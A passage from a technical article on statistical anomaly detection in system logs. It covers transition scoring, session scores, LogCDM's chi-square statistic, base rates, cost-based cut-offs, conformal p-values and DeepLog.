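Javitz and Valdes describe building such a test by sorting the possible outcomes by this ratio and adding them to the flagged set, highest first, until the set's total probability under normal behaviour reaches the permitted false positive rate, such as 0.1%. They also give an example in which rarity is misleading. A user performs an action 0.01% of the time, but the comparison population performs it only 0.0001% of the time. Although the action is rare, the user performs it 100 times as often as the comparison population does, so it is evidence of normal behaviour.

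An operator rarely knows F, but choosing a rarity score amounts to assuming something about it. Helman and Bhangoo (1997), in *A statistically based system for prioritizing information exploration under uncertainty*, studied how to rank items when most come from a common process and a few from a rare one. According to Warrender and colleagues, the simplest assumption Helman and Bhangoo considered was a uniform abnormal distribution. With m event types, the ratio is then 1/(m × P(v | u)), so it ranks transitions in the same order as raw probability does. Raw probability is therefore the best score if the foreign process picks its events uniformly at random and visits each state as often as the normal system does.

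Under this assumption, the mistake in the opening example was the cut-off. With 50 event types, F is 0.02, so each successor of C has a ratio of 0.8 and is slight evidence of normal behaviour. A 3% cut-off on probability flags every transition with a ratio above 0.67, including some that are more typical of the normal system than of the foreign one. D's rare step has a ratio of exactly 1, so it isn't evidence either way, even though its tail probability is only 0.02.

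Tail probability ranks the successors of any one state in the same order as raw probability, but it can rank steps from different states differently. It is the best score if the foreign process favours unlikely steps to the same degree in every state, for example by taking the least likely 1% of steps from each state ten times as often as normal.

A third possibility is that the foreign process uses common events in the wrong order. F(v | u) could then be P(v), the event's share of the whole log. Suppose A's rare successor, with a frequency of 0.0002 after A, makes up 10% of the log. The ratio is then 500, which is strong evidence of a foreign process. If the event occurred only after A, its share would be 0.0001 and the ratio only 0.5, although its raw probability after A would be the same.

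Javitz and Valdes considered the uniform assumption unjustified and warned that the best test for uniform misuse might be very poor at detecting real misuse. They still thought a detector should at least be able to catch uniform misuse. They were also unconvinced by using other users' normal behaviour as a stand-in for an intruder's. An early prototype had told users apart quite easily, but they doubted that an intruder would behave like another ordinary user.

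Warrender and colleagues tested the idea that rare sequences are suspicious. One of their detectors flagged only sequences of system calls that were absent from the training data. A variant also flagged sequences that made up less than 0.001% of that data. At their best settings, both detected 96.9% of intrusions on average, but the variant consistently produced more false alarms.

### States with too few visits

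A score also needs to be based on enough data. *R-MAX* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) describes a reinforcement-learning algorithm that checks this separately. The algorithm initially assumes that every action in every state earns the highest possible reward. It treats an action in a given state as unknown until it has tried it there a fixed number of times, m, and only then replaces the assumption with an estimate.

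A detector can apply a similar rule to states and report "too little data" for those with fewer than m visits. But it should not copy R-MAX's optimistic assumption, which leads the program to try unknown actions and so collect the missing data. A detector cannot control where the system goes, and if it treated unknown states as normal, a foreign process could do anything there without raising an alarm.

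The rule of three suggests a value for m. To conclude with 95% confidence that a particular unseen successor has a probability below 0.001, the detector needs about 3,000 visits to the state. In the example log, only A and at most one other state could have that many, so up to half of the live traffic would receive no verdict. A limit of 0.01 requires only 300 visits, which A and at most 16 other states could have. Operators may also be unwilling to wait for more data. Javitz and Valdes doubted that any security officer would wait a year or more before monitoring a new user.

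Add-one smoothing also prevents alarms on transitions from rarely visited states, but the detector then reports these transitions as normal, and the operator cannot tell them from well-documented ones.

The extra category need not produce a report every time the system visits B. If B is followed by the same event as in the log, there is little to investigate. If a different event follows, it is worth recording as "new, too little data" in a list that the operator reviews less urgently than the alarms. The detector can still evaluate the step that led to B, because that step belongs to another state's row, which may have many more observations.

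### From single steps to sessions

Operators often need to judge a whole session, such as one program run or one user's login. The simplest session score is the number of flagged steps within a window. Warrender and colleagues counted how many of the last 20 sequences were absent from the training data and raised an alarm when the count reached a limit, which they set between 1 and 20. They chose this score because the real intrusions they had studied produced new sequences in clusters.

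A limit above one can greatly reduce false alarms. If false alarms were independent, the example log's estimated false positive rate of 0.6% per step would mean that 11% of normal windows contain at least one, 0.6% at least two and 0.02% at least three. But real false alarms cluster. Retry loops repeat the same new transition, and a single unexpected call affects every sequence that contains it, so it can produce six mismatches when sequences are six calls long. In a table of single steps, one inserted event produces at most two new transitions.

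Counting ignores how improbable each step was. Multiplying the probabilities, as Ye and colleagues did for the last 15 events, uses this information. But Mirsky, Cohen and colleagues note in *Search Problems in the Domain of Multiplication* that the product shrinks exponentially with the number of steps, which makes ordinary and anomalous paths hard to distinguish. A single step with probability zero also keeps the product at zero until that step leaves the window.

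One of the scores they propose compares the observed path with the most and least probable paths of the same length between the same two states:

(P_observed − P_min)/(P_max − P_min).

This puts a long path in context, but a path with a zero-probability step still scores zero, so the table has to be smoothed first. The detector also has to search for the two extreme paths each time it updates the table.

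A simpler score is the average surprise over all steps of a session, as in the cross-entropy of a test set. Its expected value no longer depends on session length, but the variation around that value does. Suppose every step of a system resembles a step from D, with an average surprise of 0.14 bits. One rare step raises the average of a ten-step session to 0.59 bits, so a cut-off of 0.5 flags 18% of normal sessions of that length. A normal session of 1,000 steps would almost never reach 0.5. Averaging can also make foreign steps hard to detect in long sessions. A step with a probability of one in a million adds about 2 bits to the average of a ten-step session but only 0.02 bits to that of a 1,000-step session.

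Tail probabilities can also be combined by methods that account for the number of steps. Fisher's method sums −2 ln T over ℓ steps, where T is the tail probability of each step, and compares the sum with a chi-square distribution with 2ℓ degrees of freedom. Tippett's method uses only the smallest tail probability. If the smallest in 100 independent steps is 0.001, the combined value is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.1, which is not unusual. Tippett's method is better than Fisher's at detecting a single extreme step but worse at detecting many slightly unusual ones.

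Both methods assume that normal tail probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Those from a table of counts tend to be larger, and for steps from C they are always 1. Sanna Passino and Heard therefore also use a mid-value in *Modelling Dynamic Network Evolution as a Pitman-Yor Process*. It is the average of the tail probability and the same sum without the successors exactly as likely as the observed one. For every step from C, the mid-value is 0.5. For a session with ten steps from C and one step elsewhere with a tail probability of 0.001, Fisher's method gives a combined value of 0.91 with ordinary tail probabilities and about 0.14 with mid-values.

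They tested these scores on just over a billion login events from Los Alamos National Laboratory, where a team of testers had simulated an intrusion from four computers. Following *Network-wide anomaly detection via the Dirichlet process* (Heard and Rubin-Delanchy, 2016), they fitted a separate model to each destination computer, treating the destination as the state and the computer that connected to it as the event. They then combined the scores of each source computer's connections and ranked all 16,230 sources.

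One of the four computers ranked in the top six with every way of combining the scores, and a second was usually in the most anomalous 1%. The other two were much harder to find. With one of the combining methods, using mid-values raised the worst-ranked of the four from 15,764th to 3,756th place, which is still far too low for an analyst to reach it.

### Comparing frequencies over a session

A session can also be abnormal because common transitions occur in the wrong proportions. If D's two successors each occurred half the time in a session, no single step would have a tail probability below 0.02, and a detector with a cut-off of 0.01 would raise no alarm. Detecting such a change requires comparing the session's frequencies with those in the training log.

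The SRI detector made this comparison for commands and file names. Javitz and Valdes found that large numbers of rare categories made intruders harder to detect. An intruder who browses through many seldom-used files may use each for only about 2% of accesses, which is too close to the normal share, near zero, for the difference to be significant. The detector therefore combined the rarest files into one category, up to a total of about 1% of normal use. If 30% of the intruder's accesses fall in that category, the change is obvious. However, combining the files makes repeated use of one rare file harder to detect.

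A second category held all new commands. If these normally make up 0.1% of commands, a user should produce about 0.2 of them in 200 records, so four are clearly too many. This comparison does not require a probability for each new command.

### LogCDM's chi-square score

LogCDM, the detector for server logs by Talukdar and colleagues, applies the same approach to transitions. For each state u, it keeps a separate cell for every successor seen in the training log and pools all unseen successors in one more cell. It assigns the pooled cell a probability of λ = 0.001 and multiplies the others by 1 − λ, so the row still adds up to one. A new transition then has a large but finite effect on the score.

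To score a session, LogCDM calculates how often each state's successors should have occurred and adds up the squared differences:

X² = Σ (observed count − expected count)²/expected count.

This is Pearson's chi-square statistic, which statisticians have applied to Markov chains since the 1950s. For 100 visits to D, the expected counts are 97.9 for the common successor, 2.0 for the rare one and 0.1 for unseen successors. If the rare successor occurs ten times and the common one 90 times, X² is 32.8, almost all of it from the rare successor. The score is the sum of each transition's contribution, so an operator can see which transitions caused an alarm. For the supercomputer alarm described in the first section, a repeated error message contributed 30% of the score, and all unseen transitions together contributed 6.5%.

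Talukdar and colleagues also prove that any rule that flags only unseen transitions misses some arbitrarily large shifts in frequency. Suppose a state has at least two successors, the least likely with probability q, and a session takes that successor on every visit but otherwise behaves normally. The rule never raises an alarm, because every transition is in the training log. But each visit to the state adds 1/q − 1 to X², and the other states cannot reduce the total. If a session visits D 20 times and always takes the 2% step, X² is at least 980. The proof also covers DeepLog's rank rule if no state has more than g successors.

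### The correction for length

LogCDM has to adjust X² before it can compare sessions. If the session is normal and each state has many visits, X² approximately follows a chi-square distribution with d degrees of freedom, where d is the number of cells in the visited rows minus the number of rows. Its mean is d and its variance 2d. Dividing X² by the number of transitions n would give an average of d/n, so short sessions would look abnormal simply because they are short. LogCDM instead uses

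z = (X² − d)/√(2d),

which has a mean of about 0 and a variance of about 1 in normal sessions of any length. For the 100 visits to D with ten rare steps, d is 2 and z is 15.4.

The approximation fails when expected counts are small. Suppose a session visits D five times and one of those visits has an unseen successor. The expected count for unseen successors is 0.005, so this one step raises X² to 198 and z to 98. Yet if λ is exactly right, 0.5% of normal sessions with five visits contain such a step. In a session with 100 visits, a single unseen successor gives a z of only about 3. Talukdar and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation is loose for short sessions and does not hold when a detector also counts pairs of events two or three positions apart, as LogCDM does. They therefore use z as a score without converting it into a probability.

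The theory also treats the training table as exact. LogCDM gives unseen successors a probability of λ = 0.001 whether the log contains 5,000 visits to the state or four. In the example log, the Good–Turing estimate is 0.0002 for A and 0.012 on average for the other states, so λ is too high for A and too low for most of the rest. It also makes a transition from A that was seen once score as more unusual than one that was never seen. The successor seen once keeps its frequency of 0.0002, so on a single visit it adds about five times as much to X² as an unseen successor, which is given 0.001. Using a separate λ for each group of similar states, and pooling transitions seen once with unseen ones, would reduce both problems.

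### LogCDM's results

The complete detector combines z with two other scores. One is the average surprise of each next event under a small neural network, and the other compares a graph of the session's transitions with a graph of normal ones. LogCDM learns how to weight the three from sessions that people have labelled as normal or anomalous. These are the F1 scores on logs from a file system (HDFS) and two supercomputers (BGL and Thunderbird):

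| Detector | HDFS | BGL | Thunderbird |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogCDM | 0.984 | 0.870 | 0.850 |
| LogCDM without the chi-square and graph scores | 0.983 | 0.845 | 0.820 |
| Chi-square score alone | 0.800 | 0.550 | 0.600 |
| DeepLog | 0.908 | 0.285 | 0.033 |
| LogLLM, a language model about 1,000 times larger | 0.997 | 0.916 | 0.966 |

The chi-square score alone does better than DeepLog on the logs of both supercomputers, where DeepLog detects most anomalies but raises too many false alarms. On BGL, five out of six windows that DeepLog flagged were normal. The comparison favours the chi-square score somewhat, because Talukdar and colleagues chose their cut-offs using labelled anomalies, whereas DeepLog learns only from normal sessions. They also took the results for DeepLog and LogLLM from an earlier paper instead of running those detectors.

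Once the neural network has learned from labelled sessions, the chi-square and graph scores together add only 0.025 on BGL and 0.030 on Thunderbird. These gains are uncertain because the 95% margins of error for LogCDM's scores are 0.030 and 0.075. On HDFS the gain is 0.001, and LogCDM gives the neural network's score more than three times the weight of either of the other two.

The experiments do not include a version without the length correction. On BGL and Thunderbird, every window has 100 lines, so the correction can matter only through differences in d. On HDFS, session length varies, but the chi-square score has little influence on the result.

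## Setting the cut-off

An operator who sets a cut-off decides how many false alarms to accept for each foreign transition caught. The simplest score for the example log is a transition's count in training. A detector can flag transitions with a count of zero, at most one, or at most two. The Good–Turing estimates give the false positive rate of each setting. But a log of normal behaviour does not show how often foreign transitions occur or how many of them a setting will catch. The table below therefore assumes five foreign transitions a day, of which the three settings catch 70%, 80% and 85%.

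| Counts flagged | False positive rate | False alarms per day | Foreign transitions caught per day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60% | 300 | 3.5 (70%) | 1 in 87 |
| 0 or 1 | 1.10% | 550 | 4.0 (80%) | 1 in 139 |
| 0, 1 or 2 | 1.55% | 775 | 4.25 (85%) | 1 in 183 |

The number of false alarms for each extra catch rises further down the table. Including singletons catches one more foreign transition every two days and adds 250 false alarms a day, which is 500 for each extra catch. Including transitions seen twice adds 900 for each extra catch.

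### Base rates

Most alarms are false because only one transition in 10,000 is foreign. If π is that share, s the sensitivity and f the false positive rate, Bayes' theorem gives

share of real alarms = sπ/(sπ + f(1 − π)).

People tend to overlook π when they interpret a test result, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates it with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

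Axelsson then considers a small computer installation that produces 1,000,000 audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. With a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, 66% of alarms would be real if the detector caught every intrusion, and 58% if it caught 70% of them. With a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real even if it caught them all. The false positive rate therefore matters much more than the sensitivity. The same is true of the example log, where only one alarm in 61 would be real if the detector caught all five foreign transitions but also raised 300 false alarms.

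For half the alarms to be real at a sensitivity of 70%, the false positive rate has to fall to about 0.7 × 0.0001, or 0.007%, which means 3.5 false alarms a day instead of 300. Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms security staff will tolerate. Studies of people who run power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most of them would lose faith in a system long before half its alarms were false.

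The base rate also depends on the unit the detector classifies. Suppose it divides the day's traffic into 2,500 windows of 20 transitions and raises an alarm when a window contains at least three unseen ones. If false alarms were independent, normal windows would trigger an alarm about once every two days. If all five foreign transitions fell in one window, the detector would catch that window 84% of the time, and about six alarms in ten would be real. In practice, false alarms also cluster, so the share of real alarms would be lower. The detector would also miss foreign transitions spread over the day.

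### Weighing the errors by their cost

A detector can be worth using even if most of its alarms are false. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment although the payment is probably legitimate. The best decision is the one with the lower expected cost. If a false alarm costs 1, a miss costs C and correct decisions cost nothing, an alarm is worth checking when

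P(foreign | alarm) > 1/(1 + C).

With one real alarm in 87, checking pays if a miss costs more than 86 false alarms.

*Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* (Ulvila and Gaffney, 2003) uses the same principle to choose between settings. When the operator responds to every alarm and nothing else, the expected daily cost is the number of false alarms plus C times the number of misses. For the example log, that is 300 + 1.5C if the detector flags only unseen transitions, 550 + C if it also flags transitions seen once, and 775 + 0.75C if it also flags those seen twice. If the operator ignores the detector, the expected daily cost is 5C.

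| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|
| Below 86 | Ignore the detector |
| 86 to 500 | Flag unseen transitions |
| 500 to 900 | Include singletons |
| 900 to about 65,600 | Include transitions seen twice |
| Above 65,600 | Treat every transition as foreign |

Ulvila and Gaffney's example uses a simulated air-force network with 43 intrusion attempts in 660,000 sessions. With C = 500, the best of a detector's five settings has a false positive rate of 0.015% and a detection rate of 72%. By Bayes' theorem, only about a quarter of its alarms would be real. The operator should ignore the detector if fewer than one session in 15 million is an intrusion, and treat every session as an intrusion if more than 0.71% are.

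An operator can also mix two settings. With time for 400 false alarms a day, for example, they can check all alarms on unseen transitions and a random 40% of those on singletons, which raises sensitivity from 70% to 74%. Axelsson notes that such mixing can reach any point on the straight line between two settings, so a third setting is useful only if it does better than that line. Mixing never gives a lower expected cost than using the better of the two settings alone.

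These calculations assume that the 300th false alarm of the day does no more harm than the first. If each takes five minutes to check, 300 take 25 hours. An operator with time for only 100 checks would find about 1.2 foreign transitions a day instead of 3.5. The harm from an error also varies from case to case. Elkan points out that approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the amount of that payment. In a log, missing a foreign transition that runs a privileged command might be as bad as 1,000 false alarms, and missing any other might be as bad as 200. If the rates in the first table held for both groups, the detector should flag transitions seen at most twice in the privileged group and only unseen transitions elsewhere.

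### Quantiles of held-out scores

Good–Turing gives the false positive rate for counts. For any other score, the usual approach is to set aside some normal data as a calibration set, score it with the finished detector and place the cut-off at an empirical quantile, so that a chosen share of the scores lies beyond it. *DSDE* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sets cut-offs this way for image classifiers and reports results with 95% of normal images accepted. At 50,000 transitions a day, flagging the other 5% would produce 2,500 false alarms a day.

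Combining detectors raises the false-alarm rate further. Geng and colleagues use seven neural networks. If each independently flagged 5% of normal images, 30% of normal images would be flagged by at least one network, so the method corrects for the number of networks. They report a false positive rate of 3.31% on one set of images, compared with 11.07% for the best single network. They count normal images as positives, so these rates are the shares of foreign images that the detector accepted as normal.

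The calibration data must be separate from the training log. Every transition in the training log has been seen, so a rule that flags unseen transitions has a false positive rate of zero on that log and 0.6% on new data. But splitting a short log makes the detector worse. If the operator trains on a random half of the example log, the expected number of singletons in that half is at least 48, because some transitions that occur two or three times in the full log occur only once in the half. The estimated missing mass rises to at least 0.96%, or 480 false alarms a day.

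Counts also limit which quantiles are possible. An operator who wants a 1% false positive rate cannot get it from the count alone, because no cut-off gives a rate between 0.60% and 1.10%.

### Conformal p-values

A p-value is the probability that normal behaviour would produce a score at least as extreme as the observed one. Conformal p-values estimate it from a calibration set. If n is the number of calibration scores, then

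p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as extreme)/(n + 1).

With 10,000 calibration scores, six of them at least as extreme as the new one, p is 7/10,001, or 0.07%.

If the new transition is normal and exchangeable with the calibration data, it is equally likely to have any of the n + 1 ranks, so the chance that its p-value is u or less is at most u. Flagging every transition with p ≤ 0.001 therefore flags at most 0.1% of normal transitions on average. Tail probabilities are only as accurate as the transition table, but this guarantee holds for any score, although a poor score will miss more novel behaviour.

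The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which transitions in a log satisfy only roughly. Retry loops put identical transitions next to each other, and drift makes old and new data differ. Whole sessions from separate runs are closer to exchangeable, but a log contains far fewer sessions than transitions.

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) stress in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that the guarantee holds only on average over all the calibration sets an operator might have collected, whereas each operator has just one. With 10,000 independent calibration scores and a cut-off of 0.001, the true false positive rate lies between 0.048% and 0.171% for 95% of calibration sets. If the target is 50 false alarms a day, one operator may average 24 a day and another 85 until they recalibrate.

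Bates and colleagues therefore construct larger p-values that are valid for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 95%, but this lowers sensitivity.

Foreign transitions in the calibration data have the opposite effect. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) explains why they make conformal p-values too large. If five foreign transitions have the most extreme scores among 10,000, any new transition with a less extreme score than those five has a p-value of at least 6/10,001, or about 0.0006. At a cut-off of 0.0005, the detector would not flag that transition, even if it were foreign.

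### Lower limits on the false positive rate

The smallest possible conformal p-value is 1/(n + 1), which a transition gets when its score is more extreme than all n calibration scores. With 10,000 calibration points, this minimum is 0.01%, so the 0.007% cut-off needed to make half the alarms real would flag nothing. The operator needs at least 14,285 calibration points before that cut-off can flag any transition.

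Even then, the guarantee holds only on average. Suppose the detector flags every transition that is more extreme than all n calibration scores. The chance that the detector's true false positive rate exceeds x is (1 − x)^n, the same expression that leads to the rule of three. For 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.007%, the operator needs about 43,000 independent calibration points, or most of a day of live traffic.

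A rule that flags every unseen transition has another lower limit on its false positive rate, the missing mass, which is 0.6% in the example log. A million calibration points would give a more precise estimate of this rate but would not reduce it. Lowering a cut-off on the empirical frequency does not help either, because unseen transitions have a frequency of zero and fall below every positive cut-off. Reducing the missing mass to 0.007% would take a training log of about 17 days of live traffic if the number of singletons stayed at 60.

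The detector could instead leave some unseen transitions unflagged. New transitions from state A cause only about five of the 300 false alarms a day. If the detector flagged only new transitions from A, and half the foreign transitions started there, it would catch 1.75 foreign transitions a day and about one alarm in four would be real. But sensitivity would fall from 70% to 35%. The estimate of five false alarms also rests on one singleton, so the true number could easily be several times higher.

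### Conformal Good–Turing p-values

A conformal p-value for counts does not require a separate calibration set. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*, derive one from the Good–Turing counts. With N_k as the number of distinct labels that occurred exactly k times among n items, their p-value for the hypothesis that a new item's label is one of these is

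ψ_k = ((k + 1)N_{k+1} + k + 1)/(n + 1).

For an unseen label, k is 0 and the formula becomes (N₁ + 1)/(n + 1). Treating each transition in the example log as a label gives 61/10,001, or 0.61%.

The argument is the leave-one-out count behind Good–Turing, applied to the log with the new transition added. If that transition was unseen, the extended log has 61 singletons among its 10,001 entries, and under exchangeability any entry was equally likely to come last. Xie and colleagues prove the general statement

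P(ψ_k ≤ u and the new label occurred exactly k times) ≤ u.

They also prove that the formula is optimal. For an unseen label, no p-value can be smaller than ψ₀ if it depends only on N₁, N₂ and so on, involves no random choice, and satisfies this guarantee for every exchangeable process. The bound of 61/10,001 is therefore the best obtainable from the counts of counts alone.

The paper is about classification rather than raising alarms. Its example is face recognition, where a program must identify the person in a photograph from the photograph's features, and that person may not appear in its earlier data. The program outputs a prediction set, a list of candidate labels that should contain the right one with a chosen probability such as 90%. If the label could be new, the list must also include a "joker" that stands for all unseen labels. The test of whether the label is new determines whether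 the program can leave the joker out. Xie and colleagues assume throughout that the new item is exchangeable with the old ones, whereas a detector looks for items that are not.

Using the formula for alarms therefore means applying it to a different question. The detector can already see whether a transition is new, but it needs to know how often normal behaviour would produce a new one. The counting argument gives this rate too. This use of the formula works directly only for unseen transitions. For counts of one and two, the formula gives 52/10,001 and 48/10,001, so a detector that used these values as scores would treat a transition seen twice as more unusual than one never seen.

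The remedy is to count all entries of the extended log that are at least as rare as the new transition. This is an ordinary conformal p-value with the count as its score:

| Count in the training log | ψ_k | p-value for alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61% | 0.61% |
| 1 | 0.52% | 1.11% |
| 2 | 0.48% | 1.56% |

With a cut-off of 0.5%, the detector flags nothing. Between 0.61% and 1.1%, it flags only unseen transitions.

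The guarantee limits the chance that a normal transition is both new and flagged, not the chance that an alarm is false. In the example, about 300 of the 304 unseen transitions a day are normal, so an alarm with a p-value of 0.61% has a 99% chance of being false. Bursts violate exchangeability and can make both ψ₀ and the Good–Turing estimate far too small.

Xie and colleagues also describe a randomised version, which replaces 61/10,001 with a value chosen at random from 1/10,001, 2/10,001, ..., 61/10,001. With a cut-off of 6/10,001, a detector would flag about a tenth of unseen transitions at random. False alarms would fall to about 30 a day, but catches would also fall to a tenth, so the share of alarms that are real would stay the same.

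A third version compares features instead of choosing at random. For alarms, the detector would rank the new transition against the 60 singletons by another measure of how unusual each one is, such as how well it fits the transitions that occurred at least twice. This measure must be built without the singletons. A new transition that is more unusual than every singleton then has a p-value of 1/10,001.

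If the detector flags only unseen transitions with a p-value of at most 3/10,001, it raises at most 15 false alarms a day on average. If half of the unseen foreign transitions rank within this cut-off, about one alarm in ten is real, compared with one in 87 without the ranking. The false positive rate is well below the missing mass because the detector accepts most unseen transitions, but the rate still cannot get as low as 0.007%.

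### Thousands of tests a day

At 50,000 tests a day, a cut-off of 0.001 produces up to 50 false alarms a day on average. The Bonferroni correction sets the cut-off by dividing the acceptable chance of at least one false alarm by the number of tests. Keeping that chance at 5% a day requires a cut-off of one in a million, so the operator needs almost a million calibration points, or 20 days of live traffic.

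A less demanding target is the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls it as follows:

1. Sort the m p-values of a batch from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most αk/m, where α is the permitted false discovery rate.
3. Flag those k transitions.

The procedure was designed for independent tests, but conformal p-values are dependent because they all use the same calibration set, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) illustrates. An unlucky calibration set makes all of them too small. Bates and colleagues prove that the guarantee still holds under this kind of dependence, though again only on average over calibration sets. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) instead gives bounds on the share of false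 alarms in a given batch.

Control of the false discovery rate does not ensure that the detector finds anything. Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026), in *Beyond Validity*, point out that the procedure can flag k transitions only if the smallest possible p-value is low enough:

1/(n + 1) ≤ αk/m.

In the example, n and m are both 1,000 and α is 0.10, so the procedure has to flag at least ten items or none. If the batch contains ten anomalies and the score separates them perfectly from normal items, the procedure finds all of them. If the batch contains five, it finds 3.1% of them on average, however good the score, because it can flag them only when enough normal items also happen to have extreme scores.

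The example log is close to this limit. With 10,000 calibration points, 50,000 transitions a day and α = 0.5, the procedure flags either at least ten transitions or none. If all five foreign transitions were more extreme than every calibration score, on average about five normal ones would be too, and the total would just reach ten. With the count as the score, the procedure would flag unseen transitions only on a day with at least 610 of them, about twice the usual number, so it would raise no alarms on an ordinary day.

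With shorter, hourly batches of about 2,080 transitions, a single transition with a p-value of 2/10,001 is enough for an alarm, but the detector would raise about 50 false alarms a day on average, and fewer than one alarm in ten would be real. Most hours contain no foreign transitions, so every alarm in them is false, and the guarantee only limits the chance of any alarm in such an hour to 50%. False alarms would also come in groups, because each further small p-value raises the limit for the others. Batches also delay alarms until the batch ends and make each decision depend on the others. Hennhöfer and Preisach show that the same transition with the same p-value can be flagged in one batch and accepted in another.

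An operator may instead want a single test of whether the whole day was normal. Fisher's method combines the p-values but requires them to be independent. Bates and colleagues show that any two conformal p-values have a correlation of 1/(n + 2), where n is the number of calibration points. This correlation is small, but its effect grows as more p-values are combined. With three times as many test points as calibration points, a test designed to give a false alarm 5% of the time does so 20.5% of the time.

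For the example log, which would have five times as many, their formula gives 25%, again averaged over calibration sets. The test would raise a false alarm on 72% of days with a calibration set one standard deviation worse than average, and almost never with one that much better than average. Bates and colleagues show that suitably adjusting the critical value corrects the average rate.

### Extreme-value cut-offs

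Continuous scores, such as the average surprise of a session, allow another way to reach very low false positive rates. Extreme-value theory describes the shape of a distribution's tail, so an operator can fit a curve to the largest calibration scores and extend it beyond them. Xie and colleagues mention classifiers that use this theory to recognise unfamiliar inputs. For a wide range of distributions, the scores above a high value t approximately follow

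P(score > t + x) ≈ P(score > t) × (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here σ sets the scale and ξ sets the shape; a larger ξ means a heavier tail. When ξ is zero, the last factor becomes e^(−x/σ).

Suppose 100 of 10,000 calibration scores are above t. A false positive rate of 0.007% requires a cut-off 5.0σ above t if ξ is 0, 8.5σ if ξ is 0.2, and 3.1σ if ξ is −0.2. With only 100 scores to fit, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, so the data would often be compatible with all three values. If the operator assumes that ξ is 0 but it is actually 0.2, the false positive rate will be 0.03%. At 50,000 scores a day, that is 16 false alarms a day instead of 3.5.

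The fitted curve also assumes that normal scores beyond the range of the calibration data follow the same pattern. A monthly job missing from that data can produce scores far outside the pattern. Conformal p-values avoid this assumption by never going below 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration scores.

The method does not work for transition counts. Unseen transitions all have the lowest possible count and make up an estimated 0.6% of normal traffic, so there is no tail beyond them to extend. An operator would first need a continuous score that distinguishes between unseen transitions.

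### Cut-offs in published detectors

Many published detectors use a fixed cut-off. Mishra and colleagues chose 0.05 for sensor transitions by checking its performance on validation data, and suggest an adaptive cut-off as future work. In their text they apply the cut-off to single transitions, but in their pseudo-code they multiply the probabilities over a window and compare the product with a cut-off. If this second cut-off were also 0.05, the detector would flag a sensor that stayed in its middle temperature band for 12 readings, even though staying there is the most likely behaviour at every step. The probability of staying is 0.75, so the product over the 11 transitions is 0.75¹¹, or about 0.042.

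In *Efficient Approach for Anomaly Detection in IoT Using System Calls*, Shamim, Asim and colleagues (2023) avoid this problem by setting a separate cut-off for each segment length. They divide the system calls of a small connected device into segments, one for each pass through the program's main loop. They multiply the transition probabilities along each segment, group the segments by length and use the lowest probability in each group as its cut-off. They treat a new segment as anomalous if its probability is below the cut-off for its length, or if training contained no segment of that length or up to 5% shorter.

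This rule adapts to the data, but its false positive rate depends on the size of each group. If a group contains n normal segments and the next one is exchangeable with them, the chance that it falls below all of them is at most 1/(n + 1). This limit is about 0.1% for 1,000 segments, 20% for four and 50% for one. With 1,000 training segments spread evenly over 50 lengths, the rate could be almost 5%. It will be lower for a simple device that repeats the same calls, because identical segments have identical probabilities and none falls below the cut-off.

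Shamim and colleagues report a false positive rate of 0.86%. Like Geng and colleagues, they count normal cases as positives, so by their definitions this is the share of malicious segments that the detector accepted as normal.

Mahoney and Chan instead started from the operator's workload and compared their network detectors at ten false alarms a day. In the example log, that is a false positive rate of 0.02%. If a detector could still catch 3.5 foreign transitions a day at that rate, about one in four of its alarms would be real.

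## Replacing counts by learned sequence and density models

Add-one smoothing gives the same probability to all 40 events that never followed state A. Back-off distinguishes them only by how often they occur elsewhere in the log. If "timeout after 30 s" followed A regularly and "timeout after 31 s" never did, neither method would use the similarity between the two messages.

Counts fail when states are continuous or extremely numerous. In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) study programs that learn to play video games from the pixels on the screen. They note that the number of past visits to a state is almost always zero in this setting. A detector that flags unseen transitions would therefore flag nearly everything.

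A learned model replaces the table of counts with a function that uses the same parameters for all states. Training on one transition therefore also changes the probabilities of similar ones, so the model can rank transitions that never occurred in the log.

### Predicting the next event

*DeepLog* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2017) treats a log as a language and its event types as words. The detector works as follows:

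1. A parser maps each log line to an event type.
2. Training cuts the log into pairs of a short history and the event that came next. With a history of three events, the sequence 22, 5, 11, 9, 11, 26 gives three pairs: (22, 5, 11) followed by 9, (5, 11, 9) followed by 11, and (11, 9, 11) followed by 26.
3. A recurrent neural network reads each history one event at a time, updates an internal state at every step, and outputs a probability for every event type. Training adjusts the network's weights to make the events that actually came next more probable.
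4. In operation, the detector accepts a new event if it is among the g most probable and flags it otherwise.

DeepLog's network produces output in the same form as a row of a transition table. It uses ten events of history by default, and a table with a row for every such history would need about 400 trillion rows for 29 event types. The network avoids storing separate rows by sharing its weights among all histories.

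Du and colleagues trained it on 4,855 normal sessions from a file system (HDFS), less than 1% of the total, and compared it with a table of counts:

| Detector | Normal sessions flagged, of 553,366 | Abnormal sessions missed, of 15,200 |
|---|---|---|
| Table with one event of history | 1,360 (0.25%) | 739 (4.9%) |
| DeepLog | 833 (0.15%) | 619 (4.1%) |

The network improves modestly on the table, and its results hardly changed as the history grew longer. The table worked well only with one event of history and became much worse with more. An operator using the network therefore has less need to balance the length of the history against the amount of data per row.

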